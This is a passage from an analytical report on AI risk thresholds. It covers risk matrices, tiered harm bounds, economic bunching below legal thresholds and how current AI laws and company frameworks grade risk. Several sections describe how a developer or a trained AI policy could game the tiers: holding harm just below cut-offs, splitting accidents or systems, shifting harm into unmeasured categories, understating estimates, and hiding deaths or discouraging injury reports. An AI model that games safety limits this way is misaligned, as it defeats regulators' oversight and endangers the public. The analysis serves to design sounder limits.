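A risk matrix reduces each risk to a single rating, so it discards more information than a limit line. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks receive the same rating. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, the cell for severity level HSL-3 (700 to 40,000 deaths) and likelihood level LL-4 (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) covers risks from 0.007 to 4 expected deaths, a roughly 570-fold range.

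A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. In the following example, the severity bands are 10–999 and 1,000–999,999 deaths, and both scenarios fall in the same likelihood band, from 1 to 10 in 10,000 a year.

| Scenario | Deaths | Yearly probability | Rating | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9 in 10,000 | medium | 0.81 |
| B | 1,100 | 1.1 in 10,000 | high | 0.12 |

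Scenario B gets the higher rating but causes less than a sixth as many expected deaths. This order is defensible only if 1,100 deaths are more than eight times as bad as 900.

Cox also warns against using the ratings to allocate money for safety. A developer that reduced the probability of scenario A to 1.1 in 10,000 would prevent about 0.71 expected deaths a year, but the rating would stay at medium. Reducing the death toll in scenario B from 1,100 to 990 would prevent 0.012 expected deaths a year and lower the rating from high to medium.

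Such errors become more likely when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that severe accidents are rarer than mild ones. In Cox's example, risk is frequency times severity, and the two always add up to a constant. The matrix has two bands on each axis and rates a hazard high if frequency and severity are both high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Suppose the scales run from 0 to 1, the cut-off is 0.5 and the constant is 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 then has a risk of 0.14 and is rated low, while one with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has a risk of 0.065 and is rated medium. Every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low, so tossing a coin would give better results than the matrix, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

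Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a risk matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using mostly Canadian donor data. Frequency and severity were correlated at −0.81. The matrix nevertheless separated the low and medium risks correctly, although the hazards it rated low differed in risk by a factor of 1,000. To find a reversed ranking, they had to add four artificial hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these, with risk scores of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but rated a real virus with a score of 3 as low.

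So the error can occur with realistic numbers, but it did not occur for the real infections. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices should inform decisions without determining them. The same caution applies to AI, where small harms are common and the largest have never happened, so a negative correlation between frequency and severity is likely. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) adds that analysts cannot detect or correct for such a correlation if they have only coarse levels.

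### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox then works out how to colour a matrix so that it avoids the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his three conditions for a matrix with green for the lowest category and red for the highest:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
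- Betweenness: a small rise in both probability and severity never takes a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks get the same colour, as far as rectangular cells allow. Cox enforces this only for red and green.

Weak consistency alone means that red and green cells can't share an edge. Suppose a 3 × 3 matrix divides both scales from 0 to 1 into thirds, and the middle row has a green cell next to a red one, with the border at a severity of 2/3. A hazard just on the green side with a probability of 0.6 has a risk of about 0.4, which is higher than the risk of about 0.27 for a hazard just on the red side with a probability of 0.4. The bottom row and left-hand column can't contain red cells either, because probabilities in the row and severities in the column go down to zero, so every cell there includes risks close to zero. A consistent matrix therefore needs at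 least three colours.

Together, the conditions leave only one way to colour a 3 × 3 matrix with three colours:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | green | yellow | red |
| Medium probability | green | yellow | yellow |
| Low probability | green | green | green |

In a 4 × 4 matrix, the left-hand column and bottom row are again green, the four cells in the top right corner are red and the other five are yellow. Many published matrices break such rules. JPT's *Risk management*, an article on matrices in the oil industry, reports that most of the papers examined had matrices with inconsistent colours, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

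Copying this colouring into an AI safety rule without checking the scales would be a mistake, because with equal thirds the bottom row makes a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome green. Tenfold bands can avoid this if the lowest band starts above zero. Suppose the lowest likelihood band runs from 1 to 10 in a million, the mildest severity band from 1 to 10 deaths and the worst from 100 to 1,000. The mildest cell in the bottom row then has at most 0.0001 expected deaths and the worst has at least that many, so the worst can be red and the mildest green without contradiction. Neighbouring cells still overlap in expected deaths, so red and green can't share an edge.

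### Many green scenarios

Even a matrix with sensible colours rates only one scenario at a time, a weakness it shares with aviation's limits on single failure conditions. Suppose analysts find 50 separate ways for an AI system to kill 1,000 or more people, each with a yearly probability of one in ten million. Each gets a green rating against the earlier limit of one in a million, but their combined probability is about five times that limit.

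The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends a matrix as a screening tool to help decide what to treat first and what needs no further consideration for now. Using the matrix to decide what needs no further consideration could remove all 50 scenarios before anyone added them up.

The ratings can't be added afterwards, because a green label is not a quantity. An international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists among the method's limitations that nobody can define how many low risks amount to a medium one. Analysts who know the 50 probabilities can add them, but then they can compare the total directly with a limit and don't need the matrix.

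### Which faults tiered AI specifications share

A tiered specification has the same weakness as a limit line if someone uses it to rank systems. In the formal specification, r is the largest ratio of any tier's probability to its limit, which is v calculated only at the chosen cut-offs. r works well as a pass-or-fail test but badly as a training target. Suppose a system is at 90% of its limit for a million deaths and at 5% of its limit for ten deaths. The probability of a ten-death accident could rise 18-fold without changing r.

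Regrouping also changes verdicts under a tiered bound. Under the three-tier specification, a system with a 1.5-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 people and a system with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 both fail. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles every limit, the pair passes, with a highest ratio of probability to limit of about 0.75.

If H is the total harm over a year, two systems that pass separately can also fail when assessed as one. The earlier pair of systems, which each kill nine people a year, would fail even if every probability limit were doubled, because together they are certain to exceed the ten-death cut-off. With an F-N curve that counts each accident separately, doubling the limits would always be enough for two passing systems to pass together. A tiered AI specification therefore has to state which copies, versions and products count as one system,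 and a developer who controls that definition could exploit it.

Tiers are also as coarse as the bands of a matrix, but a drafter can fix that by adding cut-offs.

Tiered bounds avoid other faults of risk matrices. A tiered bound checks the total probability at each cut-off, so 50 small scenarios count in full. It doesn't multiply bands together, so a negative correlation between frequency and severity can't reverse a ranking. It can also handle accidents of uncertain size, which Cox finds a matrix cannot categorise objectively by severity. If an accident is equally likely to kill 10 people or 10,000, one analyst using a matrix might put it in the lower severity band and another in the higher one. A tiered bound counts its whole probability towards the limit at 10 deaths and half of it towards the limit at 1,000.

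These advantages depend on having actual probabilities. If analysts know only that each of the 50 scenarios has a yearly probability between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the total is between 0.5 and 5 in a million, a range that includes the limit of one in a million. A cautious verifier would have to assume the upper figure and reject the system, even if the true total were half the limit.

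## Gaming at the boundaries between tiers

A developer who knows the tiers of a graded bound can look for ways to comply while causing more harm than the drafter meant to allow. An AI system trained to maximize reward within the tiers can find the same ways by trial and error. There are five main ways, and simple arithmetic gives the extra risk that each allows. The calculations below compare the tiers with a smooth limit line C/n^α, using the Dutch line's values of C = 10⁻³ a year and α = 2 where numbers are needed.

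### Harm just below a cut-off

Suppose a drafter places cut-offs along the line, each r times the last, and gives each one the probability that the line sets there. The limit at a cut-off s is then C/s^α. It stays at that level until the next cut-off, rs, where the line has fallen to C/(rs)^α. An accident just short of rs can therefore be more likely than the line allows by a factor of

**(C/s^α) ÷ (C/(rs)^α) = r^α**

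With a slope of 2, the factor is 100 if each cut-off is ten times the last, 4 if each is double the last, and 1.21 if each is 10% higher.

The three-tier specification from the earlier sections allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 or more deaths, one in a million for 1,000 or more and one in ten billion for a million or more. Its tiers are wider, so the gains from gaming them are larger. An accident that kills 999 people can be 1,000 times as likely as one that kills 1,000, and an accident that kills 999,999 can be 10,000 times as likely as one that kills a million. There are no cut-offs above a million deaths, so the tiers permit human extinction with 160,000 times the probability allowed by a line drawn through the last two points and extended to eight billion deaths.

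Suppose a developer's system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people. The developer can comply by making the accident a thousand times rarer or by reducing the death toll to 999.

A system can end up at the cut-off without anyone aiming for it. Suppose an AI system decides how much of a toxic chemical to store at a site. A larger stock earns more money, but a leak would kill more people. The yearly chance of a leak is 5 in 10,000, whatever the size of the stock. Under the three tiers, the most profitable stock that complies is one whose leak would kill 999 people. Under a smooth line through the first two cut-offs, it is one whose leak would kill 15.

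The flat stretch between cut-offs also matters during an accident, because deaths after the tenth cannot affect compliance until the toll reaches 1,000. A policy that is careful up to the tenth death and then reckless up to the 999th meets the bound as easily as one that is careful throughout.

### One harm split into many events

An operator can also split one harm with n deaths into k events with n/k deaths each. How much the operator gains depends on what counts toward the limit.

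If the line limits the frequency of events, it allows C/(n/k)^α small events a year, which is k^α times the limit for the large one. It takes k small events to do as much harm as the large one, so the full harm can happen k^α/k = k^(α−1) times as often.

If the limit covers only the probability of at least one event in the year, k events that always happen together count as one. Their joint probability can be as high as C/(n/k)^α, and together they do the full harm each time, so the gain is k^α. The events must be linked for the gain to be this large. For rare independent events, the chance of at least one is nearly the same as the frequency, so the gain is again k^(α−1).

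If H is the total harm over the year, it equals n whether the deaths come in one event or in k, so splitting the event leaves the limit at C/n^α.

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 deaths, split into ten events with 100 deaths each.

| What the limit counts | Highest permitted yearly rate of the full 1,000 deaths | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of events | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| At least one event, when all ten happen together | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
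| Total deaths over the year | 10⁻⁹ | none |

The gain of k^(α−1) is sometimes justified. The usual argument for a slope above 1 treats an accident with n deaths as n^α times as bad as a single death. By that measure, k accidents with n/k deaths each are together k × (n/k)^α = n^α/k^(α−1) times as bad as a single death, and this reduction exactly offsets the higher frequency. A regulator who accepts the argument should welcome an operator who replaces one large tank with ten small ones far apart. The gain becomes a loophole when the split exists only on paper, for example if one faulty software update kills 100 people in each of ten hospitals and the operator reports ten accidents. The gain of k^α is harder to defend, because it is k times what aversion to large accidents justifies.

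AI systems are especially prone to linked events because copies of a system share its flaws. Suppose a thousand copies each kill one person in the same week for the same reason. Under a rule based only on whether any event of a given size happened, this counts as an event with one death. At a slope of 2, its permitted probability is a million times that of a single accident with 1,000 deaths.

A yearly total prevents this unless the harm spans two calendar years. If a flaw kills 500 people in December and 500 in January, neither year reaches 1,000 deaths. A limit on the total over any 12-month period would count all 1,000 together.

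### One system split into several

If a company registers one product as m separate systems, each with its own allowance, the permitted frequency of an accident with n deaths is m times as high.

The gain is larger if the systems share a flaw. Suppose the flaw kills n/m people through each of the m systems at the same time, or n people in all. For n/m deaths from each system, the line allows a probability of m^α × C/n^α. With ten systems and a slope of 2, the shared failure can be 100 times as likely as the line allows for the same number of deaths from one system. Applying the line to total deaths over the period doesn't prevent this, because each total covers only one system.

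Merging systems can also help a developer, because two systems that each fail separately may pass together under a doubled limit. A developer who is allowed to regroup products after seeing the risk estimates can pick whichever grouping passes.

### Harm moved into another category

Where deaths, financial losses and privacy breaches have separate limits, a developer can gain by changing the kind of harm a system does. The gain is the ratio of the new limit to the old one, and it is unlimited if the specification omits the new kind of harm. For example, a rule that counts only deaths would count no harm from a surgical robot that left its patients in permanent comas.

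Mistakes in converting one kind of harm to another also create loopholes. In the severity bands of *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, the $40 billion cut-off for level 4 is a tenth of what the table's own conversion gives. Damage of $100 billion is therefore at level 4, while 10,000 deaths, the same amount of harm at $10 million per death, are at level 3 and face a looser limit. On a limit line with slope α, an exchange rate that is wrong by a factor of g changes the permitted probability by a factor of g^α, so a tenfold mistake changes it by a factor of 100 when the slope is 2.

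Even a measure with no such mistakes may stop tracking harm once a system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as a case of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For instance, the number of reported injuries may closely follow the number of real injuries until a system learns to discourage reports. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable, particularly for an AI system that is good at optimising or planning.

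### Estimates that are too low

If a developer underestimates an accident's probability by a factor of c, the true probability can be c times the limit. If the developer underestimates severity by a factor of b, a limit line with slope α allows a probability b^α times higher than it should. With a slope of 2, for example, estimating half the true death toll quadruples the allowed probability. Under tiers, underestimating severity raises the allowed probability only if it moves the accident below a cut-off, but the increase is then the full difference between the tiers' limits. Under the three-tier specification, an estimate of 999 deaths instead of 1,000 raises the allowed probability by a factor of 1,000.

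A risk estimate can come out too low without anyone lying. If a route to harm has four steps and the analyst's probability for each is 30% too low, the estimate for the whole route is less than a quarter of the true risk. A company can also choose among honest studies. Suppose 90% of studies come within a factor of three of the truth and their errors are independent. A company that commissions ten and submits the one with the lowest estimate will typically report a little over a third of the true risk.

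*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the 166 expert participants generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

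### Trained policies and companies

When a company exploits a boundary, people there chose to do it or could have noticed, but a trained policy can end up exploiting one without having learned what the rule is for. Training makes whatever behaviour earned reward within the limits more likely. If harm just below a cut-off goes with higher reward, as it does at the chemical store, training moves the policy towards causing that level of harm.

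In *The AI Economist* (2020), trained agents found gaps of this kind in a simulated tax system. They earned income over ten tax periods, and a planner set a new tax schedule for each one. The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered their average tax rate. This worked because tax rates were lower in the top brackets than in the brackets below them, so a large income in one period and a small one in the next were taxed less than two medium incomes.

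The flat stretch between two tiers has an effect similar to a top tax rate of zero. After the tenth death in a year, the next 989 do not move that year into a higher tier. If the limits apply to yearly totals, a policy could therefore gain by concentrating its harm in a few very bad years.

Some ways of gaming the tiers are easier for a policy and others for a company. A policy can hold accidents just below a cut-off, break them into smaller events or shift harm into a category nobody measures, because these depend on how it acts. A company can take the legal step of registering one product as ten, although an agent able to launch copies of itself might achieve something similar. Low estimates usually come from the company, but a policy that can affect sensors or incident records could also produce them.

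Gaming by a company and gaming by a trained policy also call for different responses. Fines and liability can deter a company, but they affect a policy only if they change how someone trains it. No one can rerun a company's decisions, but an inspector can run a policy millions of times in simulation and check whether its accidents cluster just below the cut-offs.

### Bunching at legal thresholds

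Economists use the word "bunching" for a pile-up of firms or people just below a legal threshold. Bunching is most likely where the total cost jumps at the threshold. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) mentions an American example. Under the Affordable Care Act, a firm with more than 50 full-time employees could owe $2,000 for each employee beyond the first 30 if it offered no health coverage and paid too little for workers to buy their own without subsidies. Hiring the 51st employee would then cost $42,000 in penalties. The limits in a tiered bound similarly jump at the boundaries between tiers.

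Garicano and colleagues mainly study France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In French tax records from 1995 to 2007, the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. There are more firms than expected just below the threshold, starting at about 46 employees.

In their model, each firm compares its profit at 49 employees with its profit at the larger size it would otherwise choose, minus the cost of the extra duties. Firms that would have been only slightly larger stay at 49, while more productive ones grow well past 50. In one illustration, a 1% tax on labour and a small fixed cost leave no firms with between 50 and 59 employees. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main scenario, where wages cannot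 fall far enough to absorb the cost, the duties reduce national output by 3.4%.

Later work casts doubt on how many of these firms really stopped growing. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated firm sizes from social-security records, in which employers declare each worker individually, and the peak at 49 disappeared. Tax and social-security figures often differ slightly even for firms far from the threshold, but the share of firms that declared too few employees to the tax office rose from about 50% to 70% as their true size approached 50. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 exactly two, which put both at 49. The pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

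False declarations had few consequences for the firms, because the tax office generally doesn't use the figure to calculate tax and doesn't check it. They also helped firms avoid the duties. The share of firms with a works council, or at least a recent election for one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size reached 50. There was no jump when true size reached 50, even though the duty legally depends on a measure of true size.

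Garicano and colleagues also found a less distinct jump in the social-security data, though they report that their cost estimates hold up there. Askenazy and colleagues think the true cost may be smaller than such studies suggest. Whatever the cost, much of the peak at 49 seems to consist of firms that grew past 50 and reported 49. A regulator who saw only the companies' own figures could not have distinguished them from firms that had stayed small. Similarly, if many AI developers reported worst cases of just under 1,000 deaths, a regulator could not tell from the reports alone whether the developers had designed their systems to that limit or adjusted their estimates to fit it.

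Italy has a similar threshold at 15 employees. *Firm size distribution in Italy and employment protection* (2014) finds a break in the distribution at that size and estimates that removing the threshold would add about 89,000 workers. The estimate assumes that firm sizes would otherwise follow a power law and that the number of firms would stay the same.

There is less evidence about AI developers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques that could raise a model's capability while keeping its training compute below a legal threshold, but it does not measure whether developers have used them.

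### AI systems near a single limit

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI systems cluster just below graded limits on harm. The closest experiments use a single limit, and most measure whether systems break it.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight language models in simulated economic scenarios, one of which limited the size of a position. Under one of three settings for the agent's intent, the models broke the limit in 2% (GPT-5.4 and GLM-5) to 94% (Qwen2.5-7B) of the cases in which they acted. Under another setting, no model broke it. These results suggest that compliance with even a simple limit can depend heavily on the model and the situation, although breaking a limit is not the same as exploiting a boundary.

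Individual cases in *LiveMACE* (2026), an evaluation of language models as traders, come closer. The agents had to keep each asset below 15% of their portfolio. One agent noticed that its holding of the cryptocurrency ether was at 15.06% and sold $60 worth, which brought it down to 14.47%. The agent stayed just below the cut-off, but it did nothing wrong, since the rule required no more. A few such cases also can't establish how often agents do this.

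In another case, GPT-5.4 estimated its exposure to a different cryptocurrency at about 13.66% and concluded that it could buy $600 more without exceeding the cap. The independent checker recorded 19.44% after the purchase and 28.04% after another order two hours later. The agent seems to have made an honest arithmetic mistake, but a supervisor who relied on the agent's figures would have seen no breach.

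The robot experiments by Tetteh and Fleming also used one budget for total cost. In their locomotion tasks, each time step costs 1 if the robot exceeds its speed limit and 0 otherwise, so a large excess costs no more than a small one. They report total costs but not the robots' speeds, so the results don't show whether the robots settled just under the limit or went far over it when they broke it.

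Researchers could test for gaming directly by training copies of the same system on the same task, one under a single limit, one under several tiers and one under a smooth curve. If the number of accidents just below each cut-off rose under tiers, and the excess moved when the cut-offs moved, the tiers would be the likely cause.

### What the remedies achieve

A continuous curve removes the jump at each cut-off, and closely spaced tiers almost remove it. The limit for the chemical store would then be 15 deaths instead of 999. The store would still go right up to that limit, because any reward for taking risk pushes a system to use its whole allowance.

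A curve also gives developers a reason to understate severity anywhere on the scale, whereas tiers do so only near a cut-off. On a curve with a slope of 2, understating severity by 10% raises the permitted probability by 23%. Each gain is small, but the low estimates no longer cluster just below the cut-offs, where an inspector could notice them.

Adding a limit on CVaR does little to restrict harm just below a cut-off. The earlier limit caps the average toll in the worst 1% of years at 50 deaths. If only one accident is possible and it would kill s people, this limit allows it a yearly probability of up to 0.5/s.

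| Deaths | Limit under the three tiers | Limit with CVaR added | Limit on a smooth line through the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 999,999 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 8 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The CVaR limit roughly halves the permitted probabilities, but they remain 500 to 100,000 times above the line. To bring the accident with 999,999 deaths down to the line, the regulator would have to lower the CVaR limit from 50 deaths to 0.01. An accident with ten deaths would then have to be 100 times rarer than its own tier requires. Trained policies also may not be able to meet such limits. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraint on the tail in crowded navigation tasks, the policies stopped being useful before they became safe.

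A limit on expected harm works better against splitting than separate limits for each tier. Ten events that each kill 100 people have the same expected toll as one event that kills 1,000, if each occurs at the same rate, so an operator gains nothing by splitting the large event into smaller ones. Expected harm also adds up exactly across systems, so a regulator can divide one total limit among them.

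Safety margins protect against honest errors but not against a developer who knows the margin. If a regulator multiplies every severity estimate by three before applying the tiers, underestimates of up to a factor of three no longer matter, but a developer can still design for just under a third of the cut-off. To cancel the jump completely, the margin has to equal the ratio between neighbouring cut-offs. With tenfold tiers and a slope of 2, the limit for accidents at the bottom of a tier would then be 100 times stricter than the line. With cut-offs that double, it would be only four times stricter, so margins work best with narrow tiers. The American reactor guidance is more selective and counts an event in both categories if its uncertainty range crosses a boundary.

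To stop companies from multiplying their allowances, a regulator can give one allowance to a whole fleet, meaning every copy, version and product built on the same model. The regulator then has to add up the fleet's harm as well. Suppose a company's m products each get a share C/m of the old allowance, but the regulator still checks them separately. A shared flaw that kills n/m people through each product can then have a probability of

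**(C/m) ÷ (n/m)^α = m^(α−1) × C/n^α**

With ten products and a slope of 2, that is still ten times the limit for one combined accident.

The rules must also define what counts as one fleet. If a fleet is defined by ownership, a company can license its model to nominally independent firms. If it is defined by the model, a company could retrain the model slightly and call it a new one. A product uses up more of its allowance as it gains users, so the owner of a successful product has more to gain from splitting it.

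The curve, the totals and the fleet allowance all depend on estimates, and the French case suggests that who makes those estimates may matter more than the shape of the limit. The peak at 49 employees appeared in unchecked figures supplied by firms and disappeared in records that firms could not easily manipulate. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify AI thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them.

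Koessler and colleagues instead recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without being the sole basis of a strict rule, at least until estimates become more reliable. A company then has less reason to aim for an estimate of 999 deaths, because nothing follows from it automatically. But Koessler and colleagues also value thresholds for preventing motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and a company that is allowed to weigh other considerations has more room for such reasoning. A verifier also can't check a system against a rule that leaves the result to judgement.

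A drafter can deal with harm that moves into another category by limiting the means of doing harm instead of the harm itself. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. For example, a cap on the amount of chemical in the store limits deaths, injuries and pollution together, and an inspector can measure the stock. However, the cap also rules out larger stocks that would have been safe.

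### Whether the pressure to reduce harm should stop

Every limit leaves a system free to use up its allowance. One answer is to add a penalty that continues below the limit, so that less harm is always better and there is no boundary to exploit. This resembles the British rule that an operator below the limit must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Caution is needed because Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able, at least in theory, to satisfy its specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise can stop. For the same reason, they exclude unbounded evaluations of the state of the world. With a penalty on every expected death, the pressure continues, and any flaw in the measure of harm matters more the harder the system optimises it. Once the system has taken the easy precautions, it may turn to extreme ones, such as preventing people from driving,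 or hide deaths from whoever counts them.

A penalty on harm meets their condition in theory, since harm cannot fall below zero and a system with zero harm would satisfy it completely. But the world model will assign almost any useful system some chance of killing someone, so in practice the system never reaches zero harm.

The robot experiments show the difference between a target that a system can reach and one that it can only approach. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC method applies a penalty with a fixed weight for each task, and the penalty continues below the budget. On the HalfCheetah task, its policies reached zero cost, which left nothing for the penalty to reduce. On the navigation tasks, the method did not even bring the tail within the budget. The fixed penalty may not explain the success on HalfCheetah, because other methods also succeeded there.

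However, a specification that the system can satisfy relieves only the pressure that comes from the specification. A penalty pushes the system to exploit flaws in the measure of harm. Under a limit, a task such as earning as much money as possible still pushes the system towards the limit and gives it a reason to exploit gaps in the tiers. This pressure stops altogether only if the task can also be completed, as when the system has to deliver every parcel by six o'clock.

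A drafter can combine a limit with a penalty that falls to zero well below it. Suppose the system incurs no penalty while every exceedance probability is below a tenth of its limit, incurs a rising penalty above that level, and fails if any probability exceeds its limit. The system can satisfy this specification completely by keeping every probability below a tenth of its limit. If the penalty always rises faster than the reward for extra risk, the system will settle at or below that level. If the penalty rises more slowly, the system will still go to the limit, so the drafter has to know roughly how much the system gains from extra risk.

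Another option is to apply the continuing pressure to the company instead of the AI system. The system would get a bound it can satisfy, and the company would pay a charge for the remaining expected harm, as calculated by someone else. Companies also exploit flawed measures, as the French declarations show, but they do so more slowly than an optimiser in training, and a regulator can question the people responsible. The company might still pass the charge on to the system as a training penalty, so the regulator would have to inspect the training objective as well as the results.

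## Graded thresholds in AI laws and company frameworks

A graded bound needs severity cut-offs, a probability limit for each, and a rule that links the two. None of the main AI laws and company frameworks has all three. Lawmakers have tended to set one severity cut-off without a probability limit, while companies mostly grade models by capability rather than by how much harm they are likely to cause.

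### Cut-offs without probabilities

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, consider these figures clear trigger points. But the law sets no numerical threshold for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Its single severity threshold, like any yes-or-no test of harm, also puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as human extinction.

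The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar design, with cut-offs of 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires signatories to define tiers for each large-scale ("systemic") risk and explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They define the tiers by model capabilities and may add risk estimates, but the Code itself sets no death toll, sum of money or probability.

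OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy distinguishes between help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). The cut-offs for OpenAI and xAI in the table come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Document | What it grades | Deaths | Money | Probability limit | Severity and probability joined? |
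|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | one level of harm | more than 50, including serious injuries | more than $1 billion | none | no |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | one level of harm | 100 or more, including serious injuries | $1 billion or more | none | no |
| EU Code of Practice | capabilities, with optional risk estimates | none | none | none | left to developers |
| OpenAI | capabilities (High, Critical) | thousands, including grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | none | no |
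| Anthropic | capabilities (CB-1, CB-2) | none | none | none | no |
| xAI | one level of harm from misuse | more than 100 | over $1 billion | none | no |

An accident that killed 1,000 people would have twenty times the deaths needed to reach California's cut-off but might not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The documents also implicitly equate harm to people with different amounts of money. California's cut-offs equate each casualty with $20 million, xAI's equate each death with $10 million, and OpenAI's equate each casualty with very roughly $100 million.

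SB 53 gives company frameworks some legal force, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer promises only to avoid "unacceptable" risk, a court would have very little to test.

### Why company tiers measure capabilities

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, which a company uses as a stand-in for risk. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

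OpenAI's High and Critical levels refer to the same severe harm, not to different severities. A High model could make existing routes to that harm easier, while a Critical one could open new routes. Anthropic's two levels are closer to a severity scale, because a novel pathogen could kill far more people than a known one, but Anthropic doesn't give a death toll for either.

Companies grade capabilities mainly because they can test them before release. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that capability tests are relatively simple and avoid the uncertainty of estimating a harm's likelihood and severity. A risk estimate also requires facts that companies lack. Koessler and colleagues note that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious groups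 and on weaknesses in society's defences.

A drawback of capability thresholds is that models with the same capabilities can pose very different risks. Suppose two models can each guide a novice through making a toxin. Only ten vetted laboratories can use the first, while anyone can download the second. Both cross the same threshold, although the second is far more dangerous. The risk can also change while the model stays the same, for instance if more criminals learn to use it. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies they assessed had little or no commitment to monitor such changes.

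Caputo and colleagues warn that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and can miss dangers in models with uneven skills. Koessler and colleagues add that companies seem to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict.

Some laws set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model, a measure even further removed from risk. The EU's AI Act applies its stricter duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues accept compute thresholds as a first filter for models that need closer scrutiny, but not as a test of whether a model is safe enough to release.

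### How companies score on risk tolerance

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of the frameworks of twelve companies, all of which had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two researchers divided the criteria between them and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

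Risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept, was among the weakest areas. Three of the criteria concern how precisely a company states it.

| Company | Tolerance stated at least in words | Probabilities in numbers | Severity and probability both in numbers | Overall score for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
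| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Even the 10% scores in the second column are generous. OpenAI got its 10% for quantifying severe harm, although it does not say what probability of that harm it would accept. Meta got the same score for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks.

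A company could score well in the third column by stating a limit such as "less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million of economic damage per year", which is close to the example Stelling and colleagues give. This limit pairs a severity with a probability, so it is one point on a graded bound, although they call it a product of the two. No company states such a limit, so none has a graded bound.

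In their frameworks, Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. Both companies still scored 0% for stating what probability of harm they would accept.

Companies' promised safeguards are equally hard to connect to a level of risk. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). None showed in advance that its capability thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below its tolerance.

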